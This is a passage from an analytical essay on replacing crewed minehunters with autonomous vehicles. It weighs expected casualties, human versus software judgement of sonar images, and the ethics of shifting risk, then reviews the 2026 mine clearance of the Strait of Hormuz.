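|---|---|---|
| Mines missed | 2 | 5 |
| Expected casualties during the search | 20 × 0.5% × 10 = 1.0 | 0 |
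| Expected casualties in later traffic | 2 × 10% × 5 = 1.0 | 5 × 10% × 5 = 2.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The vehicle prevents one expected casualty among the crew but adds 1.5 among later traffic, so it fails the condition. It would need to find more than 80% of the mines to pass.

The number of mines, which nobody knows before a search, drops out of the inequality because it multiplies both sides equally. The planner still has to estimate the chances of a strike, and in this example the answer is very sensitive to them. If a missed mine has a 6% chance of striking later traffic, the vehicle is slightly better than the ship, and at 7% it is slightly worse. I doubt that any navy could tell those two figures apart in advance, so a result this close shouldn't settle which one to use.

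Money and time make the condition a little more complicated. For *N* mines it becomes

$$N\left[\,q\,L_s - (P_H - P_M)\,r\,L_t\,\right] > K$$

where *K* is the extra cost of using the vehicle, converted into casualties. It is negative if the vehicle is cheaper or faster. Suppose the navy would spend $10 million to prevent one casualty. The vehicle causes half a casualty more than the ship, so it would have to save more than $5 million to be the better choice. Many people would dislike that exchange, which is a good reason to report casualties and money separately before adding them up.

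The calculation should also include false alarms. They mostly waste time, but if divers inspect the alarms, frequent false ones send people back into the minefield that the vehicle was supposed to keep them out of.

### Searching twice with the vehicles

The vehicles have no crew to protect, and a navy may be able to afford several for the price of one ship. Suppose a fleet of them makes two passes over the channel in the time the ship takes to make one. If missing a mine on the first pass doesn't change the chance of missing it on the second, the vehicles miss 25% of 25% of the mines, or 1.25 mines. The expected casualties fall to 0.63, less than a third of the ship's figure.

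The assumption of independent misses does most of the work here, and it is often wrong. A mine deep in mud is as hard to see on the second pass as it was on the first. If a share *h* of the mines is invisible to the sonar, and the software misses a visible mine with probability *m*, the share still missing after *n* passes is

$$h + (1-h)\,m^n$$

If 15% of the mines, or three of the 20, are invisible to the vehicles' sonar and the vehicles still find 15 on one pass, they miss two of the 17 visible mines, so *m* is about 12%. After a second pass, they have found nearly all the visible mines but none of the three others. About 3.2 mines remain, and expected casualties are 1.62 instead of 0.63. That is still better than the ship's single pass. The vehicles lose their advantage only when nearly 20% of the mines are invisible.

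The two passes alone are unlikely to reveal this problem. About 13 of the 15 mines found on the first pass turn up again on the second. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many animals live in an area, by multiplying the sizes of the two catches and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. Here that gives 15 × 15 / 13.2, or about 17 mines. The vehicles have found almost 17 by then, so the navy would conclude that it had found nearly all of them, even though the estimate covers only mines that the sonar can detect.

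How much a second pass helps depends on why the first pass missed a mine. *Enabling Autonomous Mine Countermeasures for the NATO Alliance* (Dugelay, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes software developed at NATO's maritime research centre in La Spezia, Italy. The software maps the chance that a mine in each part of a search area went undetected, and raises that figure where the estimate is uncertain. On a map from a 2018 exercise, fields of sand ripples showed up as high risk because ripples cast acoustic shadows that can hide a mine. Looking again from a different angle addresses this problem. In a simulation based on the same data, a vehicle that met ripples changed course to run along their ridges, which reduces the shadows and might make a return visit unnecessary.

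Scanning from a new angle does little to help detect a buried mine. Dugelay and colleagues say buried targets and improvised devices may be very hard to detect with the usual high-frequency sonar, and they were building a low-frequency one because lower frequencies penetrate further into the seabed. A navy that expects buried mines would therefore do better to use a different sonar on its second pass than to repeat the first pass.

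The ship can also make a second pass. If its crew has destroyed the 18 mines found on the first pass, only two remain, so the second search adds 0.1 expected casualties. If misses on the two passes are independent, the second pass cuts expected later casualties from 1.0 to 0.1, for an overall total of 1.2.

| Search | Mines missed | Expected casualties if a missed mine has a 10% chance of a strike | The same at 20% |
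|---|---|---|---|
| Ship, one pass | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Ship, two passes, independent misses | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Vehicles, one pass | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Vehicles, two passes, independent misses | 1.25 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Vehicles, two passes, 15% of mines invisible | 3.2 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

Comparing the second row with the last would be unfair, because it assumes that the ship's misses are independent but the vehicles' are not. If one mine in 20 is invisible to the ship's sonar, the ship's two passes result in 1.63 casualties, almost the same as the vehicles' 1.62, and take twice as long.

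The right-hand column doubles the chance that a missed mine strikes later traffic. With invisible mines, the vehicles now lead to more casualties than a single pass by the ship, 3.24 against 3.0. Their total doubles because all of their casualties come from missed mines, while the danger to the ship's crew stays at 1.0. Vehicles that miss more mines are therefore better suited to a dangerous search ahead of light traffic than to an easier search in a busy port.

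### Moving people away without replacing their judgement

Replacing the ship with the vehicle takes people out of the minefield and also takes the decision about each sonar image away from them. A navy can make only the first change by having the vehicle carry the sonar while people judge its images from somewhere safe.

If those people find 90% of the mines, as they did on the ship, they miss two, and the expected casualties from one pass are 1.0. Moving the people away therefore lowers the total from 2.0 to 1.0, but replacing their judgement with the vehicle's own software raises it to 2.5. The danger to the crew is a strong argument for moving people, but it isn't by itself an argument for letting software decide. Allen and Kessel's suggestion is easy to misread on this point because using an autonomous vehicle usually means doing both.

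The figure of 90% assumes that the vehicle's sonar shows people what the ship's sonar showed them. If 15% of the mines don't show up on it, even perfect analysts can't find more than 85%, and the cost is at least 1.5. Analysts who recognised 90% of the visible mines would find 76.5% of the total, and the cost would be 2.35, only slightly lower than the software's 2.5. Before it hires analysts, a navy should find out whether its vehicles miss mines because of the sonar or the software. It can lay practice mines, collect the images of the ones the software missed, and ask experienced operators whether they can see anything in them.

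People may also judge images differently on land. They are likely to be less tired, and they can ask a colleague for a second opinion. But Wylie and Mackie's sonar operators did better when they believed the stakes were real, and the stakes may feel less real in an office than in a minefield.

### When software should make the decision

The usual argument for letting a submerged vehicle make its own judgements is that its acoustic link to its operators is slow. Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues (2011) explain the link's limits in *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*. Low-frequency sound can travel 1,000 kilometres or more, but sound at a megahertz may carry only 50 metres, and bandwidth shrinks with distance. Echoes from the surface and the bottom interfere with the signal, errors are common and the connection sometimes drops out. Even basic reports on the vehicle's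 position and condition commonly arrive tens of seconds late.

In a hypothetical case, sending 10 gigabytes of sonar images over a link that carries 10,000 bits per second would take about three months. A 10-kilobyte picture of a single contact would take 8 seconds, so 300 of them would take 40 minutes. If a filter first picked out those 300 contacts, people could judge them during the mission.

A cable solves the bandwidth problem and supplies power. However, Ho and colleagues report that cables drag in the water and often tangle in debris, and sometimes in the surface vessel's propeller. A cable also ties the vehicle to a boat, so the boat and any crew have to stay near the minefield.

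Even when communications are poor, people can judge the images after the vehicle comes back. That was the normal practice when Ho and colleagues wrote, and people rarely watched the data in real time. But poor communications are a reason for software to make the decisions that can't wait for the vehicle's return, such as whether to turn round for another look. In a 2018 exercise off Italy, the NATO centre used one vehicle to survey a wide area and others to find the contacts again and identify them. For vehicles to hand contacts to each other while still under water, something on board has to recognise a contact.

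Most of these decisions carry little responsibility, because people can correct them later. If the vehicle turns round for a rock, it loses a few minutes. If it fails to turn round for a mine, an analyst may still spot the mine in the first set of images. Declaring a channel open carries more responsibility, because ships will act on it. A navy could let software steer the search and still have people examine the images before declaring the channel open.

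The main drawback of that arrangement is the time they need. In the invented channel, human judgement lowers the expected casualties on one pass from 2.5 to 1.0. Relying on the software makes sense only if the wait would cause more than 1.5 casualties, perhaps because a besieged town beyond the minefield is running out of medicine. In peacetime, few delays of a day or two would cause close to that many.

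A shortage of analysts can turn a short delay into a long one. Suppose six vehicles each record for 20 hours a day, producing 120 hours of images. An analyst who works six hours a day at twice the speed of recording covers 12 of those hours, so the navy needs ten analysts. If it has two, the backlog grows by 96 hours of images every day. Adding vehicles speeds up the search but makes the backlog grow faster, so a navy that buys a fleet to get its second pass may not have enough analysts to review the images.

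Even then, full replacement isn't the obvious next step. A filter like the one in the earlier example could reduce the number of objects people have to judge. A navy could also send the data ashore after the vehicle returns and have analysts far from the operation review it.

The case for letting software decide is strongest when people would add very little. With two passes and 15% of the mines invisible, the software's expected casualties were 1.62. Perfect analysts looking at the same images would still miss the three invisible mines, resulting in 1.5 expected casualties. Their work would prevent 0.12 expected casualties, and a navy might well do more good by spending the money on a sonar that can detect mines in mud.

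These figures leave out one drawback. Ho and colleagues note that nobody can be sure that an autonomous vehicle has carried out its task as programmed. If its software reports no mines in the northern half of a channel, the vehicle may have searched that half and found nothing, or it may never have gone there. A person looking through the images is likely to notice that half are missing. A navy that relies on the software needs a separate check on where the vehicle went.

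### Simple rules against experts

All of this assumes that the machine is the less able judge. Allen and Kessel cited a paper with evidence that this may be wrong. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl, compares two ways of reaching a conclusion from the same information. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the information in their head. In the actuarial method, a fixed rule based on how earlier cases turned out gives the answer, with no human judgement. In nearly all of the roughly 100 studies considered, the rule did at least as well as the experts.

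Such a rule can be simple. In one of their examples, psychologists used a personality questionnaire to judge whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic. The rule added three of the patient's scores, subtracted two others and diagnosed psychosis if the result was 45 or more. On 861 patients, it was right 70% of the time. The 29 human judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best was right 67% of the time.

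Later work had similar results. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface to a reissue of his original book. The preface cites an analysis of 136 studies from many fields, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinician.

Allen and Kessel warned about applying this evidence to military tasks, and I think they were right. A rule of this kind depends on new cases resembling old ones. That is fair to assume for patients who fill in the same questionnaire, but not for new mines on unfamiliar seabeds. Outcomes are also hard to record at sea. A hospital eventually learns what was wrong with most of its patients, but a navy may never learn that it missed a mine unless a ship hits it.

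Minehunting also differs in the form of the information available. In the example above, the questionnaire had already turned each patient into a set of numbers, and the rule only had to combine them. In minehunting, much of the difficulty is getting from a grainy image to anything a rule could use. The evidence is therefore most relevant to classifying an object once a person or machine has measured its length, height and shadow, and much less relevant to whether software will notice the object in the first place.

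An expert can also use a fact that the rule doesn't cover. In Meehl's example, a rule predicts quite reliably that a certain man will go to the cinema this week, but somebody who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Similarly, a sonar operator may know that fishermen dumped old oil drums in a bay when the software doesn't take this into account. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often, and lose more by overruling correct answers than they gain by catching wrong ones. A navy that lets operators overrule its software should record how often they turn out to be right.

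Since 2002, progress in the neural networks described earlier has strengthened the case for software more directly. If the software finds as many mines as people do, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and the replacement condition holds whenever the search is dangerous at all. Having people judge images from safety would then prevent no more casualties than using software, so the navy may as well save their time. But this applies only where somebody has shown that software finds as many mines as people do over a whole search.

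### Who bears the risk

Adding up casualties treats a sailor on the minehunter and a passenger on a later ferry as interchangeable, which many military ethicists would object to. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) describes the central question of military ethics as whether to place risk on combatants, non-combatants or the mission. A navy that sends a less able vehicle moves risk from its own crew to whoever sails through next. If it searches again to compensate, it moves some of that risk to the mission by delaying it.

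In 2010, the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended the use of remotely piloted aircraft with what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, other things being equal, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must choose a means that doesn't expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. The means also mustn't violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. Strawser concluded that militaries fighting for a just cause have a duty to use drones.

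The duty to use drones instead of crewed aircraft applies only if the military can do so "without a significant loss of capability", a condition that Erich Riesen quotes in an essay for the Blog of the APA, *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). A drop from 90% of mines detected to 75% is surely significant. Riesen extends the principle to autonomous weapons, and to psychological and moral harm as well as death, but the duty to deploy these weapons covers only systems that follow the laws of war as well as human-controlled ones do on average. Neither version of the duty gives much support to replacing people with a machine that is plainly worse.

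Both versions strongly support having people judge the vehicle's images from a safe place, because this keeps detection at 90% and removes the danger to the crew. Strawser had almost exactly this case in mind.

The replacement condition and Strawser's principle conflict over the two-pass fleet when 15% of mines are invisible. The fleet finds 84% of the mines, fewer than the ship, but total expected casualties fall from 2.0 to 1.62. The crew's fall from 1.0 to zero, while those in later traffic rise from 1.0 to 1.62. The fleet is therefore better unless a casualty in later traffic counts for more than about 1.6 casualties among the crew. A single pass by the vehicles is better than the ship only if a casualty in later traffic counts for less than two-thirds of a crew casualty, so a planner who prefers it on grounds of safety alone is valuing the crew above the people in later traffic.

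The philosophers Michael Walzer and Avishai Margalit objected to this kind of preference in 2009, during a debate about Israel's war in Gaza. Walzer had long argued that soldiers must try to spare civilians, not just avoid harming them on purpose, and must accept some danger to themselves in doing so. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, retells Walzer's example of Frank Richards, a soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first in case civilians were inside, although any Germans could then have come out shooting.

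Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, had argued instead that a state has a special duty to protect people in territory it effectively controls, whether or not they are its citizens. Elsewhere, they argued, it must try to limit harm to civilians but needn't risk its soldiers' lives to do so. They wrote in The New York Review of Books that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state owes him a justification for risking his life.

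Margalit and Walzer replied with a series of imagined cases. In each, Hezbollah fighters seize an Israeli kibbutz, and the army has to take it back. The people trapped inside are Israelis in the first case, American supporters of Israel in the next, then American critics of Israel, and finally Lebanese villagers whom the fighters have brought in as shields. It seems wrong for the soldiers to take less care in some cases than in others. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) explains the resulting rule that a commander should decide how much harm to civilians is acceptable as if they were all citizens of his own state.

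Under this rule, the navy should ask whether it would send the same vehicle if the next ship through the channel were carrying citizens of the navy's own country. This test is especially useful where most of the later traffic is foreign merchant shipping, as in the Strait of Hormuz, which navies cleared in 2026.

However, Margalit and Walzer were writing about soldiers who attack and so impose a risk on civilians themselves, whereas a minehunter removes a risk that somebody else created. Margalit and Walzer accepted that a state may put its soldiers in danger to rescue its own citizens without owing the same to everyone else. In a later exchange with Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, they named police protection as something that the United States owes its own citizens but not Afghans. Clearing a foreign port looks more like police protection than like an attack, so a navy that does it imperfectly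 may have done nothing wrong.

That defence weakens once the navy announces that the channel is open. Ships then enter because of what it told them, so it is partly responsible for any harm from the mines it missed. Publishing the residual risk and letting captains decide may not be enough, as Margalit and Walzer's answer to Kasher and Yadlin suggests. Israel had made more than 150,000 warning calls in Gaza, but some people can't leave when an army warns them, because they are old or ill or have nowhere to go. A crew whose employer orders it through the channel, or islanders who depend on one ferry, may have just as little choice.

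Luban points out that how people describe such a decision can already assume an answer. Attacking from a safe distance offloads risk onto the innocent if we normally expect soldiers to protect civilians, while attacking at close quarters is heroic if we normally expect soldiers to be protected, even though the facts are the same. Similarly, a vehicle that finds 75% of the mines can look like a danger to later traffic or simply an improvement on no search at all. According to Luban, the law doesn't settle how much risk soldiers must take, because it requires them to do everything feasible to avoid unintended civilian casualties but doesn't define "feasible".

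The best reply to the worry about shifting risk is Olsthoorn's point that remote systems sometimes reduce the danger to everyone. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO aircraft bombed from high altitude and lost nobody in combat, but critics argued that lower flights would have been more accurate. The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this shift of danger from aircrews to civilians "risk transfer". A drone can fly lower and more slowly than a crewed aircraft because nobody is on board, so its operators may be better able to tell civilians from fighters. Refusing to use drones could put both pilots and civilians in more danger merely to prove the pilots' courage.

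The same thing can happen under water. If the vehicles' misses are independent, two passes leave later traffic with 0.63 expected casualties, compared with 1.0 after the ship's single pass, and the crew is safe as well. Neither group bears more risk, so it doesn't matter how the navy weighs them against each other. If people judge the images from safety and find 90% of the mines, later traffic is as safe as it would be after the ship's pass, and the crew is much safer. The moral dispute only matters for options that increase the risk to later traffic, so a navy should look hard for an option that avoids this before it tries to settle the dispute.

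Some people have a better claim to protection than others. According to a letter to The New York Review of Books, death and injury are an occupational risk for professional soldiers but not for conscripts. By that reasoning, volunteers who clear mines have accepted more danger than ferry passengers. If the later traffic is a convoy of naval volunteers, there is less reason to treat the two groups differently, and the simple total of expected casualties is probably a fair guide.

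Keeping crews out of danger can also change what a navy decides to do. Olsthoorn notes that militaries use drones for killings in countries where they would never have sent a crewed aircraft, so the relevant comparison may be with no attack at all. Likewise, a commander who has uncrewed vehicles may open a channel he would otherwise have left closed. The vehicle's 2.5 expected casualties should then be compared with the consequences of keeping the channel closed, not with the 2.0 expected from a crewed search.

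Who makes the choice also matters. Luban would rather leave such decisions to the officers who write the rules than to soldiers under fire, since anyone in danger naturally puts their own life first. A minehunter's captain has reason to want a vehicle to go instead, while a shipping company has reason to want the most thorough search, whatever the danger to the crew, so neither should set the acceptable residual risk alone. Casualty figures can't settle the separate question of who must answer for a missed mine.

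## What happened when navies replaced crewed minehunters

In September 2025 the US Navy retired its last crewed minehunters in the Persian Gulf. Less than six months later the United States was at war with Iran, which has thousands of sea mines. Other navies were also replacing their minehunters, whose crews work in or near mined water, with uncrewed craft that people control from further away.

The crewed ships had never found every mine. Mines have damaged three American warships in the Gulf since 1988, injuring dozens of sailors, according to Michigan Public's *Is the U.S. Navy ready to clear sea mines* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Mine Gap* (2026) recounts how a mine tore open the hull of the frigate Samuel B. Roberts in April 1988. Wills's *A Brief History of U.S. Naval Mine Warfare in the Persian Gulf* (2026) reports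 that mines damaged the cruiser Princeton and the amphibious ship Tripoli in 1991, despite American sweeping and hunting. A machine can therefore match the old ships without being perfect, but a navy has to know how well it performs.

### Keeping the ship out of the minefield

Belgium and the Netherlands designed their new force to hunt mines from a distance. Hock, who led the project for the Belgian armed forces, describes the plan as it stood in 2022 in *The Belgian – Dutch replacement MCM programme* (MCM stands for mine countermeasures). In May 2019, an industrial consortium won the contract to build twelve ships and about 100 drones, as part of a ten-year programme worth around €1.8 billion. The two navies expected the first ship at the end of 2024 and the complete force in 2030.

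The ship stays outside the mined area and sends in an uncrewed boat to do the old minehunter's job. The boat can tow a synthetic aperture sonar or carry an underwater vehicle that has one. A reusable remotely operated vehicle then identifies the object the sonar found, and a second, expendable one destroys it. The boat can also carry divers, so people can still be sent into the mined area.

Hock listed seven faults in the existing ships, including danger to crews, slowness, and little ability to deal with buried or drifting mines. Hock expected a new ship to detect mines in a mined area at least twice as fast as an old one, and compared the ships on speed because their ways of working are otherwise hard to compare. Speed can make up for a lower detection rate if it allows a useful second pass. But Hock gave no detection rate for either kind of ship, and that is the most important number for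 applying the balance principle.

The plan does address trust. Hock distinguished between "operating risk", which comes from maintenance, training and immature technology, and "operational risk", which comes from a commander's decision and the trust behind it. Hock also listed four things crews need before they trust an autonomous tool, including a match between how people use it and what it is for. This match is close to the balance principle, but Hock presented it as a condition for trust, not as a test of whether the tool is good enough.

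Britain had uncrewed equipment ready to send to the Gulf during the war. In early June 2026, the auxiliary ship RFA Lyme Bay was carrying a new underwater mine disposal system while Britain and France finished planning a multinational clearance (Schuler, *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*, 2026). The British minehunting force had reached the Middle East by 24 June (Schuler, *UK Minehunting Force Arrives in Middle East*, 2026).

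### The American ships and their replacements

The US Navy's Avenger-class minehunters have wooden hulls with a fibreglass skin, which keeps their magnetic field weak enough for them to work inside a minefield. The Navy commissioned 14 of them from the 1980s onwards and based four in Bahrain. Forecast International's *Strait of Hormuz Under Threat of Mines* (2026) reports that the Navy retired the Bahrain ships in September 2025. That left only four Avengers, all in Japan.

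Three littoral combat ships, the Canberra, Santa Barbara and Tulsa, replaced the crewed minehunters. These larger aluminium ships have to stay outside mined water and send in helicopters and uncrewed boats. Sam Howard, a retired captain who had commanded a minehunter, said the purpose was to keep sailors out of the minefield, but that the automation was not yet as effective as crewed systems had been (Military Times, 2026). Allen and Kessel described this trade of ability for safety in 2002, and it is worthwhile only if the loss of ability is small enough.

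The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), could not say how large the loss was. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* was published in March 2026, within weeks of the start of the war. The chapter *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* found that the Navy had supplied too little data to determine whether the minehunting equipment was effective. The Navy had run no operational tests of the ship with this equipment in fiscal 2025 or, according to the previous year's chapter, in fiscal 2024.

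| Equipment | Job | What was known by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laser detector on a helicopter | Finds mines near the surface | Low reliability before the Navy began using it; too little data since |
| Neutraliser launched from a helicopter | Destroys mines | Same as above; an earlier test report said it couldn't neutralise most mines in the Navy's threat scenarios |
| Sonar towed by an uncrewed boat | Finds mines in deeper water and on the seabed | The Navy approved full production in fiscal 2023; DOT&E's chapter gives no detection rate |
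| Sweep gear towed by an uncrewed boat | Sets mines off by imitating a ship | "Not operationally suitable"; ready for use 29% of the time in a 2022 report |

The missing data concerned the two helicopter systems. The Navy had put them into service in fiscal 2016 without the usual initial operational test. It later gave the testers some data from ships at sea, but not enough, and its programme office told them it didn't intend to carry out the evaluation they still needed. DOT&E therefore could not judge whether the system was effective.

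Each ship carries two uncrewed boats. If each boat had sweep gear that was ready 29% of the time, and the two sets broke down independently, the chance that at least one was ready would be 1 − 0.71², or about 50%. A planner who assumed that the gear was always ready would overestimate how much sweeping the ship could do in a month, even if the gear set off every mine it passed.

The Secretary of the Navy had already certified in June 2025 that the new ships, together with the Navy's "expeditionary" minehunters, met the requirements for the Middle East. These minehunters are small teams, including divers, that don't depend on a dedicated minehunting ship. In terms of the balance principle, the certification gave the new ships heavy responsibility before anyone had measured their ability. The ships might still have been good enough, but the testers did not have the evidence the certification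 needed.

### The leaked briefing

Around the time of the certification, a Navy director responsible for mine countermeasures spoke frankly to international naval observers about the system's faults. Hunterbrook Media later obtained the briefing and its slides, and Spendley and Johnston reported their contents in *Demining Hormuz*. Hunterbrook has an affiliated investment firm that may trade on its reporting. Hunterbrook disclosed that the firm held no positions related to the article when it was published, but that this could change.

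According to the briefing, each mission with an uncrewed boat required more than four hours of maintenance beforehand and another hour and a half to calibrate the navigation and sonar after launch. On several missions the sonar recorded nothing, and the crew found out only when they analysed the data afterwards. Such a mission has no chance of detecting a mine, however good the sonar or the operator. If somebody checks every recording and repeats the failed searches, the damage is mostly lost time. It would be much worse if a commander took the absence of alarms to mean the area was clear.

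The crews also had trouble identifying mines. American doctrine requires a camera to confirm what the sonar has found, but the cameras had failed even in fairly clear water off southern California. In the murky Gulf, a ship that followed this doctrine might detect a mine and be unable to confirm it. The briefing recommended identifying mines from detailed sonar images instead, as other navies do.

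The boats' communications range was also so short that the mother ship had to work near or inside minefields to keep the boat's antennas in view. Of all the faults in the briefing, this one weakens the case for replacement most, because the replacement condition depends on keeping the crew clear of mines. A bigger metal ship on the edge of a minefield could leave its crew in more danger than a wooden one designed to be there. Military Times also reported the need for line of sight but said that the ship must remain outside the minefield, which would reduce the area the boats could search.

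Some of the criticism has outside support. Ethan Connell, a mine warfare analyst at George Mason University, told Military Times that the system had reported both too many and too few mines in tests with dummy mines off California. Without numbers, those results can't be plotted as a point on an ROC curve. Connell also gave nearly the same preparation times as the briefing, although both may come from the same Navy presentation.

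Experienced officers disagreed about the replacement systems. Anthony Cowden, a retired captain, worried that the Navy could declare a new system ready for use even if it swept only a tenth as effectively as the old one. Mike Sparks, who had commanded one of the retired ships, was sceptical at first but now expected the technology to succeed. He recalled that people had doubted the Avengers too, and that crews had made them work in Iraqi rivers, which they weren't designed for. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, called the new equipment "a very, very good package" when fully working, but still considered purpose-built ships the best solution (Navy Times, 2026).

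Military Times credited the Navy's minesweepers with clearing more than 1,000 mines off Kuwait during the Gulf War. This record is weaker evidence for the old ships than it looks, because a count of mines cleared doesn't show how likely the ships were to detect a mine. Nobody in the dispute gave a detection rate for the Avengers or their replacements.

### Mines in the Strait of Hormuz

When the war began on 28 February 2026, none of the three littoral combat ships with minehunting equipment was in the Gulf, and the four retired Avengers were on their way to the United States for disposal. Wills defended moving the new ships out because they lacked the defences to survive Iranian missile attacks, and thought the Avengers would probably have had to leave as well. Trevithick (2026), in *Flurry Of Navy Minesweepers Appear To Be Heading Toward The Middle East*, also thought it prudent to leave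 the Gulf, but found it unclear why the Navy had sent two of the ships as far as Southeast Asia.

News organisations reported in the second week of March that Iran had begun laying mines in the strait. On 13 March the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said there was "no clear evidence" of any (Ceder, 2026, *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines*). Later that month CBS News reported two types, the Maham 3 and the Maham 7. According to Trevithick, the Maham 3 floats on a mooring, the Maham 7 sits on the seabed, and both respond to a passing ship's noise or magnetic field without contact. On 10 April The New York Times reported that Iran had lost track of some of the mines it had laid.

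The American clearance began publicly on 11 April, when two destroyers sailed through the strait. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that they had begun "setting conditions" for clearing mines and that underwater drones would join within days (*U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). But an American official told Axios that the purpose was freedom of navigation (*U.S. warships cross Strait of Hormuz for first time*, 2026). Trevithick points out that neither destroyer had mine-clearing equipment, though their sonars might have helped to spot mines.

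The Tulsa and two of the Avengers based in Japan were sailing west at the time. On 23 April, President Trump said that American minesweepers were clearing the strait and ordered them to triple their effort. Two days later, Fortune (2026) found no indication that warships were clearing mines there, but noted that the Navy's divers and small bomb-disposal teams in the region are harder to see.

On 4 May the Navy warned merchant ships that the usual lanes were extremely hazardous because of mines it had not fully surveyed, and directed them to a route further south, through Omani waters. Hegseth told reporters the next day that this lane was safe (Ceder, *Pentagon assures safe passage through Strait of Hormuz despite presence of mines*, 2026). Allen and Kessel had also recommended rerouting ships to reduce the consequences of a missed mine. While traffic stayed on the southern route, a mine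 that searchers missed in the main lanes was much less likely to damage a ship.

The Financial Times published the fullest account of the clearance on 6 September, citing people familiar with the mission. The Jerusalem Post, in *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz*, and Stephen N R (2026), in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*, both relay it. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar, mostly at night. When they found a suspicious object, small teams of divers could approach it from inflatable boats, then attach and detonate an explosive charge. Robotic craft could also destroy mines. No one had reported any American casualties.

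The littoral combat ships seem to have had little or no part in this. The Jerusalem Post reports that all three had been in the Indian and Pacific oceans since at least early June, and Israel Hayom's *Secret Navy SEAL operation in Strait of Hormuz revealed* (2026) reports that Navy minesweepers stayed outside the area throughout. The ships may have helped in April or May, but there is no good evidence that they did. The work fell largely to the kind of expeditionary force that the certification had treated as a complement to the ships.

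### What "clear" meant in August

President Trump announced on 25 August that the Navy had removed or detonated every mine in the strait's international waters. Three days later, in a video reported by Janes, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, claimed more narrowly that the internationally recognised transit routes were free of Iranian mines. He credited divers, Navy SEALs and air power, but did not mention the uncrewed craft described in the Financial Times account.

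Cooper didn't say how many mines the Navy had removed (Slayton, 2026, *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*). The Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant shipping, still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes. It said surveying and clearance were continuing throughout the strait (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). This doesn't necessarily contradict Cooper, since the Navy could have removed every mine it knew about and missed others.

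The rest of the record is just as hard to reconcile.

| Question | One account | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| When did Iran lay the mines? | News reports say from about 11 March | Slayton dates the mining to early April |
| How many were there? | The International Maritime Organization estimated about 80 in June | The Financial Times cited only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May |
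| Did a ship hit one? | Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed on 31 August that a supertanker had hit two | Maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes by early September |
| Does anyone know where they all are? | Iran's deputy foreign minister said that only Iran did | American officials said in April that Iran had lost track of some |

Iran gained from exaggerating the number of mines, because fear alone keeps ships away. The United States gained from announcing that they were gone. The absence of confirmed strikes is better evidence than either government's word, but it proves less than it seems to. Cooper said that American forces had helped 1,500 vessels through the strait. If each had the same chance *x* of hitting a mine, the highest value of *x* that is reasonably consistent with no strikes comes from

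$$(1-x)^{1500} = 0.05$$

which gives about 0.2% per voyage. That sounds small. But the strait averaged about 138 transits a day in 2025, and at that level of traffic a risk of 0.2% would mean a strike every three or four days. The true risk may well be far lower, but 1,500 safe voyages can't establish that. Many of those ships also took the southern route, so their safety is weak evidence about the main lanes.

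Shipping companies seem to have drawn a similar distinction. Executives and security advisers told the Financial Times that they were confident about the southern part of the strait, where the Americans had been sending ships, but less sure about the rest. War-risk insurance cost up to ten times its prewar price, or as much as about $10 million for a typical supertanker. Part of that increase was due to missiles and drones, which would have kept the strait unsafe even if every mine had been cleared. On 25 August, for example, a projectile hit a tanker just above the waterline.

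A cleared lane may not stay clear, either. The American military said that on 30 August it had struck rocket launchers on the Iranian island of Larak that were about to fire mines into the strait. Connell told the Financial Times that Iran was "certainly trying to re-mine". A mine found in October may therefore be one that the search missed in July or one that Iran laid in September.

### Why weeks became months

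The clearance took about 20 weeks, counting from the destroyers' transit to Cooper's announcement. In mid-April, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, had told a conference in London that uncrewed systems could clear the strait within a few weeks if Iran did not substantially oppose them. *UDT 2026* (Dee, 2026) gives the assumptions behind the wargame that produced this estimate.

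The wargame involved two minefields, each 40 by 100 kilometres. A sonar that covers a strip 600 metres wide needs about 70 passes to cover one field. The plan was to cover both fields twice, which would take 280 passes of about 10 hours each. Seven uncrewed boats and 14 underwater vehicles would carry the sonars. If they split the 2,800 hours equally and never stopped, they would finish in less than six days.

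Maintenance alone doesn't explain the difference. If only the seven boats searched, and each scan needed the five and a half hours of preparation described in the leaked briefing, 280 scans at 15.5 hours each would take 4,340 hours, or about 26 days for seven boats. Repeating failed recordings would add to this, but the sonar would have to fail on about four missions in five for the search to take 20 weeks. The real search also had to cover only the shipping lanes, a much smaller area than the wargame's two minefields.

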